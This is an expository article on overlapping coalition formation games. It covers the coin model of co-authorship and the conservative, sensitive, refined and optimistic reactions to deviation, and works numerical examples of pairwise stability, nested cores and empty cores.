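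Having several coins also lets players share credit in a new way. At a share of 0.8, two heavy players with one coin each can't write a stable paper together, but with two coins each they can write two papers and take turns as first author. Ackerman and Brânzei call this a rotation.

### A triangle of three players

With only two players and one joint paper at a time, nobody else can react to a deviation. With three or more players, others can react, so one has to compare the current structure with the one that results after the deviators have moved and the others have responded, rather than with the one that results from just adding or cutting a link.

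Ackerman and Brânzei illustrate this with three players in a triangle. To put numbers on such a case, suppose that $d$ is 2, credit is equal, and each pair shares one paper:

- Players 1 and 2 each put in a coin of size 2. The paper earns 16, or 8 each.
- Player 1 puts in another coin of size 2 and player 3 a coin of size 1. The paper earns 9, or 4.5 each.
- Player 2 puts in another coin of size 2 and player 3 a coin of size 4. The paper earns 36, or 18 each.

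Player 2 also has a third coin of size 2 in a solo paper, which earns 4. In total, player 1 gets 12.5, player 2 gets 30 and player 3 gets 22.5.

No single player gains by dropping a paper. If player 1 leaves player 3, for example, the freed coin earns 4 alone instead of 4.5. Player 3 loses a paper but can't retaliate, because it shares no other paper with player 1. Player 2 loses nothing and continues as before.

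Now suppose players 1 and 2 deviate together. Player 1 takes the coin out of the paper with player 3 and combines it with player 2's spare coin in a second joint paper, which earns them 8 each. Player 2 would like to keep working with player 3 and hasn't touched their joint paper. But player 3 has lost the paper with player 1 through a deviation that included player 2. Ackerman and Brânzei assume that player 3 then drops every project with either deviator, including the valuable one with player 2.

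| Stage | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The triangle | 12.5 | 30 | 22.5 |
| Players 1 and 2 start a second paper | 16 | 34 | 19 |
| Player 3 drops player 2 | 16 | 20 | 17 |

Both deviators gain in the second row, so the triangle would be unstable if the test stopped there. But the test uses the third row, where player 3 has retaliated and player 2 ends with 20 instead of 30. Player 2 therefore refuses to deviate, even though player 3 would lose another 2 by retaliating.

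The other pairs can't block either. Players 1 and 3 could both leave player 2 and write a second paper together with their coins of sizes 2 and 4, while keeping the paper they already share. Player 1's payoff would rise to 22.5, but player 3 would still get 18 from one paper and 4.5 from the other. Players 2 and 3 could combine player 2's spare coin with player 3's small one. Player 3 would again gain nothing, and player 1, after losing a paper with player 3, would also drop the one with player 2. So the triangle is pairwise stable.

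### What counts as being hurt

This definition assumes what Chalkiadakis and colleagues call a sensitive reaction, in which players hurt by the deviation end all their joint work with the deviators and everyone else carries on. Under what Chalkiadakis and colleagues call a refined reaction, player 3 would keep the untouched paper with player 2. The second row of the table would then be the final outcome, and players 1 and 2 would block the triangle. A claim that a structure of overlapping coalitions is pairwise stable is therefore incomplete without the reaction it assumes.

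The reaction can matter even with two players, if they share more than one paper. Suppose player 1 has coins of sizes 3 and 1, player 2 has two coins of size 3, credit is split equally and $d$ is 2. They write one paper with two coins of size 3, which earns them 18 each, and another with coins of sizes 1 and 3, which earns them 8 each. Player 2's coin in the second paper would earn 9 alone. But if player 2 drops that paper, player 1 drops the first one too, and player 2's total falls from 26 to 18, so player 2 stays in both. With a refined reaction, player 2 would drop the second paper, keep the first and get 27.

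Ackerman and Brânzei count a player as hurt when one of the player's projects is discontinued, even if the player's payoff rises. If player 1 left the bad paper, player 2 would immediately gain, since the freed coin would earn 9 instead of 8. Player 2 would still count as hurt and would drop the good paper as well.

A player's payoff can also fall without the player counting as hurt under Ackerman and Brânzei's criterion. In Jackson and Wolinsky's model with two separate pairs of co-authors, the payoffs of players 1 and 4 each fell from 3 to 2 when their partners started a paper together. Nobody had ended a paper with either player, so under the criterion neither was hurt and neither would retaliate. This cannot happen in the coin model, where a player's payoff depends only on the papers that player is part of, and those stay the same unless they end.

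## How might the remaining players react to a deviation?

In Chalkiadakis and colleagues' construction example, whether company 2 should quit or scale back the campus project depends on how company 1 would react. To assume a particular reaction is to assume what company 2 can still earn from the projects they share.

A joint project is one whose members include at least one deviator and at least one non-deviator. The question of how the remaining players might react doesn't arise for projects that contain only deviators, because the deviators can rearrange those as they like.

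### Four reactions

Let $S$ be the deviating group and $c$ a joint project. The project earns $v(c)$, of which player $i$ receives $x_i(c)$, and $c'$ is what remains of the project after the deviators withdraw some or all of their resources.

| Reaction | What the non-deviators do | What the deviators get from $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | They stop paying for all joint work with the deviators | $0$ |
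| Sensitive | Those who lost a project to the deviation end all joint work with the deviators | $\sum_{i\in S}x_i(c)$ if no non-deviating member of $c$ is in a project that the deviators withdrew from, otherwise $0$ |
| Refined | They continue every project that the deviators left untouched | $\sum_{i\in S}x_i(c)$ if the deviators withdrew nothing from $c$, otherwise $0$ |
| Optimistic | They accept any change to a project that still covers their own shares | $\max\{0,\; v(c')-\sum_{i\notin S}x_i(c)\}$ |

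The table lists the reactions from harshest to most generous. Deviators never get less under a reaction further down, so more deviations become worthwhile and fewer structures are stable. The conservative core is the set of outcomes that no group can block under a conservative reaction. The sensitive, refined and optimistic cores are defined the same way, each using its own reaction.

In a later paper, Chalkiadakis and colleagues compare the rules using three projects, one with players 1 and 3, one with players 2 and 3, and one with all three players. Player 3 quits the project with player 1 and keeps its contributions to the other two unchanged. Under a conservative reaction, player 3 receives nothing from either remaining project. Under a sensitive reaction, player 3 still receives its payoff from the project with player 2, who has lost nothing, but not from the three-player project, because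 player 1 is in it. Under a refined reaction, player 3 receives its payoff from both.

Suppose player 3 gets 4 from the project with player 1, 5 from the project with player 2 and 3 from the three-player project, for a total of 12. The resources player 3 has in the project with player 1 could earn 8 elsewhere, while those in the other two projects are worthless outside them. If player 3 quits the project with player 1, player 3 gets 8 under a conservative reaction, 8 + 5 = 13 under a sensitive one and 8 + 5 + 3 = 16 under a refined one. So player 3 stays only if the others would react conservatively. If player 3's payoff from the three-player project were 6 instead of 3, the current total would be 15. Quitting would still yield 13 under a sensitive reaction, so it would be worthwhile only under a refined one.

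The sensitive rule is newer than the other three. Chalkiadakis and colleagues' original paper of 2010 doesn't include it. Zick and Elkind (2011), in *Arbitrators in Overlapping Coalition Formation Games*, introduced it under that name, and Zick, Markakis and Elkind (2014), in *Arbitration and Stability in Cooperative Games with Overlapping Coalitions*, describe it as based on a new idea. (The later paper with the three projects credits all four rules to the 2010 paper, which is a mistake.)

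Zick and Elkind count a player as hurt if the deviators withdraw anything from one of that player's projects. In Ackerman and Brânzei's coin model, that player then loses the project, because taking a coin out of a joint paper ends it. When players can divide their resources more finely, even a withdrawal too small to affect anyone's income triggers retaliation under this rule.

Zick and colleagues also describe a version in which players retaliate on behalf of others they care about. If player 2 cares about player 1 in the example above, player 3 also loses the income from the project with player 2, and the result is the same as under a conservative reaction.

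### The two companies with numbers

Chalkiadakis and colleagues turn the construction example into what they call a threshold task game. Each player has some units of a resource, such as time or money, and each task requires a certain number of units. A team earns a fixed sum if it commits enough units and nothing otherwise. Players can complete as many tasks of each type as their resources allow.

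Player 1 has 4 units and player 2 has 6. A large task needs 5 units and earns 15, and a small task needs 4 units and earns 10. Alone, player 1 can earn 10 from a small task, and player 2 can earn 15 from a large one. Together they have exactly enough units for two large tasks, the campus and the hospital, which earn 30 in total.

With only two players, every group has one or two members, so the core test is the same as the pairwise test. Sensitive and conservative reactions also lead to the same stable outcomes, because every joint project includes both players and a withdrawal by either hurts the other.

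Suppose first that player 1 puts 1 unit into the campus and 3 into the hospital, while player 2 puts 4 into the campus and 2 into the hospital. If player 2 gets 8 from the campus and 6 from the hospital, for a total of 14, player 2 does better by leaving both projects and earning 15 alone. Even the harshest reaction can't prevent this, since player 2 no longer needs anything from player 1.

Now consider three outcomes in which each player earns 15. In each cell, player 1's figure comes first.

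| Outcome | Units in campus | Units in hospital | Pay from campus | Pay from hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 4 | 3 and 2 | 7 and 8 | 8 and 7 |
| B | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 | 3 and 12 | 12 and 3 |
| C | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 | 7 and 8 | 8 and 7 |

The players can't both gain by moving together, because they already earn the most possible with their ten units. Player 1 can't gain alone, since even a small task would take all four of its units and earn only 10. So only player 2 might deviate. Player 2 now earns 15, and the next table shows the most it could earn by deviating.

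| Outcome | Conservative | Refined | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 17 | 17 |
| B | 15 | 15 | 17 |
| C | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Outcome A is stable only under a conservative reaction. Player 2 has 4 units in the campus, which bring in 8 now but are enough for a small task worth 10. If player 1 responds by ending the hospital project, player 2 is left with 10. Under a refined reaction, player 2 keeps the 7 from the hospital and ends up with 17. Player 1 can't finish the campus with 1 unit and drops from 15 to 8.

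Outcome B survives a refined reaction because player 2 has only 3 units in each project. Leaving one project frees too few units for any task, and leaving both earns 15, no more than player 2 gets now. Under an optimistic reaction, player 2 can do better by withdrawing just 1 unit from the campus. The 4 units that remain there are enough for a small task worth 10, of which player 1 takes the usual 3 and player 2 keeps 7. Player 2 also withdraws all 3 of its units from the hospital, adds the 1 from the campus, and completes another small task alone for 10, for a total of 17.

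Player 1 loses the 12 from the hospital but still receives the usual 3 from the campus. An optimistic reaction protects the non-deviators' income only in projects that still pay the deviators, so player 1 cooperates at the campus even though player 2 has just ruined the hospital project. The reaction is called optimistic because it is what deviators hope for, and Chalkiadakis and colleagues themselves call it quite optimistic to expect this.

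Outcome C uses the same units as outcome B but divides the money more evenly. If player 2 tries the same deviation, player 1's share of the reduced campus is 7 instead of 3, which leaves 3 for player 2, whose total would be 13. Reversing the roles of the two projects brings in only 12. Outcome C is therefore stable under all three reactions.

The players' total payoffs are identical in all three outcomes, so a test based only on totals could not distinguish them. Under refined and optimistic reactions, it also matters which project each payment comes from and how many units a player could withdraw from that project.

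### Why a refined reaction can still be strict

Under a refined reaction, deviators keep their income from projects they leave unchanged but lose all their income from any project they change, even if the change does no harm. Chalkiadakis and colleagues admit that players are unlikely to deviate by increasing their contribution to a project, but under their definition, even these players would lose their income from it.

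Suppose player 1 puts all 4 units into the campus and player 2 adds 3, for a total of 7. The campus needs only 5, so player 2 could remove 2 units without affecting it. Player 2's other 3 units are in a second project that is too small to earn anything. Moving the 2 spare units there would complete a large task worth 15. If player 2's share of the campus is 12, the move should bring their total to 27, but under a refined reaction, player 2 loses the 12 and gets only 15.

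This outcome wouldn't last anyway, because the players earn 15 between them but could earn 10 and 15 by working separately. It only illustrates the rule, under which partners who lose units they weren't using respond by giving up a contributor's useful work.

A milder rule would let the deviators keep their pay from any project whose earnings haven't changed. Chalkiadakis and colleagues mention this option, then move on to the more lenient optimistic rule, which also lets deviators keep something when the project's earnings fall.

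The zero in the optimistic formula is easy to overlook. Wang, Song and colleagues (2015) omit it in *Overlapping Coalition Formation Games for Emerging Communication Networks*, which applies the theory to wireless devices that share resources. They write the optimistic payment as $v(c')-\sum_{i\notin S}x_i(c)$, so deviators would owe the other players any shortfall in their shares. In outcome B, player 2 would owe player 1 the 12 lost at the hospital, and the deviation would bring in 5 instead of 17.

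Wang and colleagues conclude that every profitable deviation raises total earnings. This is true under their formula, where deviators must make up all losses and so can gain only if the total grows. Under the original rule, however, player 2's profitable deviation from outcome B cuts the total from 30 to 20. Without the zero, the rule isn't generous. It would even stabilise the division in which player 2 gets 14 but could earn 15 alone, because player 2 would have to compensate player 1 for leaving.

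An assumption about how the remaining players react can also be too generous to the deviators. In Aubin's 1981 theory of fuzzy games, players who withdraw 40% of their resources from a project expect to keep 60% of their old income from it, whatever happens to the project. Chalkiadakis and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example in which two players have 10 units of resources each. A task that needs 20 units earns 20, and one that needs 7 units earns 9. The players do the 20-unit task together and get 10 each. Neither would gain by leaving, since a player with 10 units can earn only 9 alone, and together they can't earn more than 20.

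Under Aubin's assumption, however, the players can each withdraw 7 units, complete two of the smaller tasks for 18, and still expect 30% of their old income, which is another 6. They expect 24 in total, so the original arrangement is unstable under this assumption. But the 6 units left in the big task earn nothing, so the players would actually get 18.

### A general way to describe reactions

The four rules don't cover everything that partners might do. In an example from Zick and colleagues, a vendor has agreed to sell one ton of sugar to buyer 1 for \$500 and two tons to buyer 2 for \$900. Buyer 3 then offers \$700 for one ton. If the vendor cancels the sale to buyer 1 and sells that ton to buyer 3, income rises from \$1,400 to \$1,600. If buyer 2 hears about it and cancels too, the vendor is left with \$700 and two unsold tons. This is a two-player deviation, because buyer 3 has to agree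 to it, but whether the vendor profits depends on how buyer 2 reacts.

Contracts often specify a different reaction, such as a fine. If cancelling the sale to buyer 1 cost \$250, the vendor would end up with \$1,350 even if buyer 2 stayed, and so would keep the original deal. Partners may also blacklist a vendor who breaks agreements. An outsider who wants to disrupt a market might pay the vendor to break them.

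To cover all these cases, Zick and colleagues use what they call an arbitration function. It takes three inputs:

- the current outcome, meaning the projects and how their members divide the earnings
- the group that deviates
- the resources that the group withdraws from each joint project.

For each joint project, the function returns the total amount the project will pay the deviators. If the amount is negative, the deviators pay a fine. The conservative, sensitive, refined and optimistic rules are examples of such functions.

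The function must take the withdrawals as an input because they can't always be inferred from the resulting structure. Suppose player 1 puts everything into project X, while players 2 and 3 each put half their resources into X and half into project Y. Players 1 and 2 then start a project with all of player 1's resources and half of player 2's. Player 3 now has half in a solo project and half in a project with player 2, whether player 2 withdrew from X or Y.

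The same outcome can arise in two ways. If players 1 and 2 both left X, Y is untouched and player 2 keeps the income from it under a refined reaction. If player 1 left X and player 2 left Y, the project that players 2 and 3 still share is what remains of X. Because X has changed, player 2 gets nothing from it. Chalkiadakis and colleagues let the deviators choose whichever version suits them better. Zick and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by recording each withdrawal.

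The function that determines what deviators receive must meet two conditions. First, deviators can't receive more from a project than what is left after the other members get their old shares, or more than zero if nothing is left. The optimistic rule always gives them this maximum, so no function that meets the condition gives them more. Second, deviators who withdraw less must never receive less. Partners can't, for example, give a payoff to those who leave a project entirely while punishing those who only cut back.

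### Comparing what a group has with what it could get

Zick and colleagues use this framework to reduce stability to a comparison of two totals. Let $p_S$ be what the members of group $S$ earn together in the current outcome. For a given set of withdrawals, add up the following:

- the most that the group can earn from the resources it has withdrawn and those in projects made up only of its own members
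- the payments that the arbitration function awards the group from its joint projects.

Let $A^*(S)$ be the highest total that the group can reach by choosing its withdrawals. The theorem says that an outcome is stable if and only if

$$p_S \geq A^*(S)\quad\text{for every group } S.$$

In outcome A with a refined reaction, player 2 earns 15 but could earn up to 10 + 7 = 17 by deviating, so the condition fails. In outcome C, the condition holds for player 1, for player 2 and for the two together.

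What a group has to consider when working out $A^*(S)$ depends on the reaction:

- Under a conservative reaction, it gets nothing from joint projects and should take everything out. Its best deviation payoff is simply what it can earn by itself.
- Under a sensitive reaction, it chooses which outsiders to break with. Once it has hurt an outsider, it loses its pay from every project with that player, so it should leave all of them completely.
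- Under a refined reaction, it chooses which joint projects to leave. Partial withdrawals are pointless, since they cost as much as leaving.
- Under an optimistic reaction, it also chooses how much to withdraw from each project.

Blocking requires every deviator to gain, so it isn't obvious that comparing totals is enough. Suppose any two players, or all three, can earn 6 from a project, and a player alone earns 1. All three work together and get 2 each. If two of them formed a pair and the third worked alone, they would earn 7 in total, so the condition fails for the group of three. But they can't all gain from this, because the third player would get 1. The theorem guarantees only that some players within the group can block. Here, two of them can do so by forming a pair, which raises their joint earnings from 4 to 6.

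Suppose players 1 and 2 can raise their combined earnings by deviating, but only player 1 gains. Player 1 can then pass player 2 some of the money from the projects they share. If this makes player 2 better off while player 1 still gains, they block together.

Suppose player 1 gives up everything received from projects shared with player 2 and is still better off. The gain must then come from player 1's other projects, and player 1 can make the same changes to those alone. This withdraws less than the joint deviation, so the remaining partners give player 1 at least as much as they did under that deviation, and player 1 blocks alone. Zick and colleagues' proof applies the same reasoning to larger groups by separating the members who gain from those who don't.

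The comparison therefore also works for pairwise stability. If a pair could earn more in total by deviating, then either both players can block together or one can block alone, and the pairwise test covers both cases. It is enough to compare totals for individuals and pairs, although finding the best deviation can be hard even for one pair.

The theorem requires that, for any given set of resources, some arrangement achieves the highest possible earnings. This would fail if every project earned 1 however little its members put in, because they could always earn more by splitting projects into smaller ones.

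It also requires that members of a project can divide its earnings freely, which rules out models with fixed shares. In Ackerman and Brânzei's coin model, for example, comparing totals would count the smaller joint paper at an 80% share as unstable, because the two authors could earn more in total from the bigger one. But the pair doesn't block the smaller paper, because authors can't transfer credit.

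## How does the assumed reaction change which structures are stable?

If one reaction always leaves deviators with at least as much as another does, any outcome that is stable under the first is also stable under the second. Zick and colleagues state this for arbitration functions in general. For the four standard rules, this means the optimistic core lies inside the refined core, which lies inside the sensitive core, which lies inside the conservative core.

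### Why the cores are nested

Chalkiadakis and colleagues had already proved the ordering for the conservative, refined and optimistic cores by turning each deviation under one rule into a deviation under a milder rule.

Suppose a group gains by deviating under a conservative reaction. It gets nothing from its joint projects, so all its income comes from resources it uses by itself. Under a refined reaction, the group can withdraw everything from every joint project and earn the same income.

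Now suppose a group gains from a deviation under a refined reaction. It keeps its old payoff from the joint projects it left unchanged and gets nothing from those it changed. Under an optimistic reaction, an unchanged project still earns what it did before, so the group still gets its old payoff after the outsiders receive their old shares. It gets zero or more from the projects it changed. The same deviation therefore gives the group at least as much under an optimistic reaction as under a refined one.

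The same reasoning applies to the sensitive rule. Under it, deviators receive a payoff from a project only if they have hurt none of the outsiders in it. This means they left that project untouched, so they would also receive a payoff from it under a refined reaction.

The construction company example shows that some of these cores differ. With two players, a sensitive reaction is the same as a conservative one, so outcome A is in the sensitive core but not the refined core. Outcome B is in the refined core but not the optimistic core. The conservative and sensitive cores can differ only when there are at least three players.

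A milder reaction can also change where a player's income has to come from. In an example from Zick and colleagues, players 1 and 2 have a project that takes half of player 2's time and earns 40. Player 2 spends the other half on two identical projects with player 3, which earn 20 each. Working alone, player 2 can earn 1 with each quarter of their time, so they need at least 4 in total.

Suppose player 2 gets 2 from the project with player 1, 2 from one project with player 3 and nothing from a second project with player 3. This is stable under a sensitive reaction. If player 2 quits the unpaid project, player 3 ends the paid one as well, leaving player 2 with 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, the same as before. Under a refined reaction, player 2 can quit the unpaid project, keep the other two and get 5. Player 2 can still get a total of 4 in a stable structure under this reaction, but each project with player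 3 must pay player 2 at least 1.

(Zick and colleagues begin with another division, in which player 2 gets 4 from one of the projects with player 3 and nothing from the other two. They call it stable under a conservative reaction, but it isn't. Players 2 and 3 get 40 between them and could earn 42 without player 1.)

If two reactions can't be ranked from harsh to mild, neither set of stable structures need contain the other. A sensitive reaction and a fine of 1 for quitting a project are an example. A player who would gain 0.5 by quitting a project, and shares no other project with that partner, quits under the sensitive reaction but not under the fine. The opposite holds for a player who would gain 2 by quitting but shares another project worth 5 with the same partner.

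### The ordering for one and two players

The ordering also holds in Ackerman and Brânzei's coin model, where only one or two players may deviate, because the deviators can themselves drop whatever others would have dropped. Ackerman and Brânzei don't compare reactions, and the proof for the core doesn't directly cover their model.

When someone ends a joint paper in the coin model, both coins go back into solo papers unless their owners find another use for them. A conservative reaction leaves the deviating players with no papers shared with outsiders. If one or two players gain from a deviation even then, they can gain as much under a sensitive reaction by ending all those shared papers themselves as part of the deviation. The outsiders are hurt but have nothing left to withdraw, so the deviators end up with the same papers and the same payoffs.

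Suppose instead that the deviating players gain under a sensitive reaction. Under a refined one, they can themselves end the papers that the hurt outsiders would have ended. Nobody retaliates further, so again they get the same payoffs. Pairwise stability under a refined reaction therefore implies pairwise stability under a sensitive one, which in turn implies pairwise stability under a conservative one.

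This argument compares each player's payoff separately, so it doesn't require transferable credit, but it assumes that deviators can drop papers with outsiders while rearranging their own. Under Jackson and Wolinsky's narrow test, two players who add a link can't cut others in the same move, so a harsh reaction could help them by ending a link they wanted to cut.

In the coin model, the optimistic and refined rules make the same structures stable. This is because a coin is either in a paper or not, so nobody can scale back a contribution, and an author who leaves a paper gets no credit for what the partner does next.

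### Two co-authors who take turns

Ackerman and Brânzei (2012), in *Research Quality, Fairness, and Authorship Order*, prove that co-authors can overcome a convention that divides credit unequally by taking turns as first author. Suppose two players each have two coins of size 1 and write two joint papers, with each player first author on one. Whatever the first author's share $\varphi$, this structure is pairwise stable, puts every coin into a paper of the hardest kind available, and gives each player half the credit for half the work.

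The proof relies on retaliation. A player might want to leave the paper on which they are second author, but the partner would then end the pair's other paper too.

For example, let $d$ be 2 and $\varphi$ be 0.8, and suppose the partners agree on the author order. A joint paper earns 4, of which the first author gets 3.2 and the second 0.8. Each player therefore gets 4 in total. A coin in a solo paper earns 1.

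A player who leaves the paper on which they are second author earns 1 from the freed coin instead of 0.8. If the reaction is refined, the player keeps the other paper, and their total rises from 4 to 3.2 + 1 = 4.2. If the reaction is sensitive or conservative, the partner ends the other paper, and the player's total falls to 1 + 1 = 2. The two players can't both gain by moving together, because they already earn 8 between them, the most that four coins of size 1 can earn. So the rotation is stable under sensitive and conservative reactions, but not under a refined one.

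For other values of $\varphi$, the payoff from leaving under a refined reaction is $4\varphi+1$, which exceeds 4 when

$$\varphi>\tfrac{3}{4}.$$

For general $d$, the threshold is $1-2^{-d}$, so it rises to 0.875 when $d$ is 3. The second of two equal authors with one coin each starts to prefer working alone at the same threshold. Under a refined reaction, taking turns doesn't help, because each paper has to be worthwhile for its second author on its own. Under retaliation, a player has to judge the two papers together.

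An early version of the theorem uses the term "refined pairwise stable" for the rotation, but its proof assumes that the partner drops the other paper, which Zick and colleagues call a sensitive reaction. Under a refined reaction as Chalkiadakis and colleagues define it, the theorem would fail for every $\varphi$ above the threshold.

Retaliation keeps unfair structures stable as well as fair ones. Suppose the two players have 12 coins of size 1 each and write 12 joint papers at a share of 0.8, but player 1 is first author on only one of them. Player 1 gets 3.2 + 11 × 0.8 = 12, the same as from 12 solo papers, while player 2 gets 36. If player 1 left only some of the papers, they would lose the rest too. The players can't both gain by moving together, because their combined earnings are already at the maximum of 48. This structure is as stable as one in which each player is first author on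 six papers and gets 24.

A rotation can sometimes be stable without retaliation. Ackerman and Brânzei also consider a "conference tier", a minimum weight below which a paper earns nothing. If the tier is 2, a coin of size 1 is worthless alone. The second author on a joint paper then prefers 0.8 to nothing, so the rotation is stable under a refined reaction too.

### Three co-authors in a triangle

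Now suppose three players each have two coins of size 1, and each pair has one joint paper. Player 1 is first author on the paper with player 2, player 2 on the paper with player 3, and player 3 on the paper with player 1. Each player is first author once and second author once, so each again gets 4 when $\varphi$ is 0.8.

Player 1 is second author on the paper with player 3 and considers leaving it. Leaving would hurt player 3, who shares no other paper with player 1 and so has nothing to end in response. Under a sensitive reaction, player 2 would keep working with player 1, having lost nothing. Player 1 would then get 4.2, the same as under a refined reaction. Only a conservative reaction, in which player 2 also stops working with player 1, lowers that payoff to 2.

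No two players can block the triangle under a conservative reaction, because they would lose their papers with the third player and could earn at most 8 from their four coins, which is what they get now. The table gives a player's payoff after leaving the paper on which they are second author, and whether the structure is pairwise stable.

| Reaction | Two players: payoff after leaving | Stable? | Three players: payoff after leaving | Stable? |
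|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 2 | Yes | 2 | Yes |
| Sensitive | 2 | Yes | 4.2 | No |
| Refined | 4.2 | No | 4.2 | No |

At a share of 0.75 or less, both structures are stable under all three reactions. Above 0.75, the number of papers each pair shares matters. Under a sensitive reaction, only the partner a player leaves can punish that player, and only if the two share another paper. In the triangle, only a third party who wasn't hurt by the departure can deter it.

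This reduces the three players' total payoff. They can earn at most 12 from their six coins, and only if every pair has a joint paper. Under a sensitive reaction, no such structure is stable at a share of 0.8, whatever the author order, because every second author can leave without being punished. But a rotation between players 1 and 2, with player 3 working alone, is stable. Players 1 and 2 get 4 each and player 3 gets 2, for a total of 10. Player 3 would like to replace player 2, but player 1 would still get only 4 from a rotation with player 3. If player 1 took first authorship every time to get more, player 3 would get less than the 2 from working alone.

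The conservative core and the sensitive core also differ in the triangle. Suppose the players can divide each paper's earnings freely, and each player gets 3.2 from one paper and 0.8 from the other, for a total of 4. Under a conservative reaction, a player alone can earn 2, two players can earn 8 and all three can earn 12, so no group can gain and the outcome is in the conservative core. Under a sensitive reaction, any player can leave the paper that pays 0.8 and end with 4.2, so the outcome is not in the sensitive core.

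In Jackson and Wolinsky's co-author model, the efficient pairs, in which each player gets 3, would be stable if old partners retaliated. If players 2 and 3 started a paper together and players 1 and 4 responded by ending theirs, players 2 and 3 would have only each other and get 3 again, instead of the 3.25 they would get if players 1 and 4 stayed.

### When nothing is stable

So far, the reaction has determined whether a particular structure is stable. It can also determine whether any structure is.

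When the two players have two coins each and the share is 0.8, there are four kinds of structure. None is stable under a refined reaction, because some deviation blocks each of them.

| Structure | Payoffs | What blocks it | Deviators' new payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone works alone | 2 and 2 | Both players start a rotation | 4 each |
| One joint paper and two solo papers | 4.2 and 1.8 | The second author leaves | 2 |
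| Two joint papers with the same first author | 6.4 and 1.6 | The second author leaves both | 2 |
| Rotation | 4 and 4 | Either player leaves the paper on which they are second author | 4.2 |

The players can cycle between structures. Starting from the rotation, player 1 leaves a paper and gets 4.2, which reduces player 2's payoff to 1.8. Player 2 then leaves the remaining paper, and both work alone and get 2 each. Both would then gain from a new rotation.

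With more players, there is still no stable structure under a refined reaction, as long as everyone has two coins of size 1. The second author on any joint paper gains 0.2 by leaving, so no structure with a joint paper is stable. If there are no joint papers, any two players can deviate by starting a rotation. Under a sensitive reaction, two players have exactly one stable structure, the rotation. The first three structures in the table are unstable under that reaction too, because nobody has anything left to punish the deviators with.

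All this assumes that partners can agree on the author order. In their existence results for players with one coin each, Ackerman and Brânzei assume instead that a fixed rule decides who comes first when the coins are equal. They show that equal players then always have a stable structure, and that everyone working alone is stable when the share is at least $1-2^{-d}$.

The same reasoning applies when each player has two coins. If player 1 must always come first, player 2 gets 1.8 from one joint paper and 1.6 from two, so player 2 prefers to work alone and get 2. Everyone working alone is then pairwise stable under every reaction. The fixed rule restores stability by ruling out the rotation, which would have earned the players 8 instead of 4.

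### Empty cores

When members can divide earnings freely, whether the core is empty can depend on the assumed reaction. Chalkiadakis and colleagues give two games as examples, but one of them doesn't show this.

That game is meant to have outcomes in the conservative core but none in the refined core. Three specialists have 3 units each, and four helpers have 1 unit each. A large task is worth 100 and takes 2 units from a specialist and 1 from a suitable helper. Each specialist has one dedicated helper, and the fourth helper can work with any specialist. The specialists can also use 2 of their units on a small task worth 2. Together, the players can earn at most 302, from three large tasks and one small one.

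Chalkiadakis and colleagues consider an outcome in which the helpers get nothing, each specialist gets 100, and the two specialists who do the small task get 1 more each. They argue that the third specialist can't take a place in the small task under a conservative reaction, because a specialist who deviates loses a helper and the 100 they earn together. But helpers can deviate too. The third specialist, one of the other two, and the dedicated helpers of both currently get 201 in total. If these four left together, they could complete two large tasks and a small one for 202, and divide the money so that all of them gain.

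No other division is stable either. Any two specialists and their dedicated helpers can earn 202, so they must receive at least that much. Adding these amounts over the three possible groups counts each of the six players twice, so the six would need at least 303. The conservative core of this game is therefore empty as well.

A smaller game proves that the claim is still true. Three players have 2 units each. A large task takes 1 unit from every player and earns 300. A player can also use 1 unit alone to earn 2, and two players can use 1 unit each to earn 5 together. The best total is 300 + 5 + 2 = 307.

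Suppose the large task pays each player 100, players 1 and 2 split the 5 equally, and player 3 earns the 2. Under a conservative reaction, a player who deviates alone can earn at most 4, and two players at most 10, so the outcome is stable. It is also stable under a sensitive reaction, because if players 1 and 3 teamed up, player 2 would lose a project and end the large task in response.

Under a refined reaction, players 1 and 3 keep their payoffs from the large task. They now get 4.5 from their other units and could get 5 by combining them. No matter how players 1 and 2 split their 5, one of them gets at most 2.5 and can gain by joining player 3. Chalkiadakis and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, every outcome in any of their cores has the highest possible total, so outcomes with a lower total aren't in the core either, and the refined core is empty.

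Chalkiadakis and colleagues' other game does show, as intended, that the refined core can contain outcomes when the optimistic core is empty. Three players have 8 units each. A large task takes 6 units from every player and earns 300, and a small task takes any 4 units and earns 2. After the large task, each player has 2 units left, so any two players can complete a small task together, but all three together can complete only one.

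The following outcome is stable under a refined reaction:

| Player | Units in large task | Units in small task | Pay from large task | Pay from small task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 100 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 100 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 100 | 1 |

No two players together have 4 units in the small task, so no pair can leave it and complete another. Players 1 and 2 each have an unneeded unit in the large task, but they would lose their 100 if they took it out.

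Under an optimistic reaction, players can withdraw their spare units without losing anything, because the large task still earns 300. In any outcome that earns the full 302, some player gets part of the 2 earned by the small task. The other two players can each withdraw their 2 spare units, complete a small task by themselves and split that player's part between them. The optimistic core is therefore empty.

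In this game, everyone working alone is pairwise stable under all four reactions. Each player completes two small tasks and gets 4, for a total of 12. Two players together have 16 units, enough for four small tasks worth 8 in total, so they can't both gain by working together. The assumed reaction makes no difference because there are no joint projects when everyone works alone.

Under an optimistic reaction, however, no outcome that includes the large task is pairwise stable. If nobody does the small task, two players can start one with their spare units. If somebody does, two players who together get less than the full 2 can block as before. An outcome worth 12 is therefore pairwise stable while every outcome worth 300 or more is not, because starting the large task takes three players but blocking over the small one takes only two.

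In this game, a milder reaction can also make stability depend on how players allocate their resources, even when total earnings are the same. Suppose all three players put exactly 6 units into the large task, players 1 and 2 put 2 each into the small one, and player 3 leaves 2 idle. This arrangement also earns 302. But the small task earns only 2, so either player 1 or player 2 gets at most 1 from it. That player could do the task with player 3 instead and split the 2 so that both gain. The arrangement is therefore unstable under a refined reaction, however the players divide the money.

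Zick and colleagues prove that, under a conservative reaction, if a set of payoffs is stable with one structure that earns the highest total, players can get the same stable payoffs from any other structure that earns it. In this game, the payoffs of 100.5, 100.5 and 101 carry over to the new arrangement if the large task pays 99.5 each to players 1 and 2 and 101 to player 3, and the small task pays 1 each to players 1 and 2.

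In some games, at least one outcome is stable even under the most generous reaction. In a linear bottleneck game, a project's earnings are proportional to the smallest contribution among the members it needs. *Cooperative Games with Overlapping Coalitions: Charting the Tractability Frontier* (Zick, Chalkiadakis and colleagues, 2014) proves that such games always have an outcome in the optimistic core, and therefore in the other three cores.

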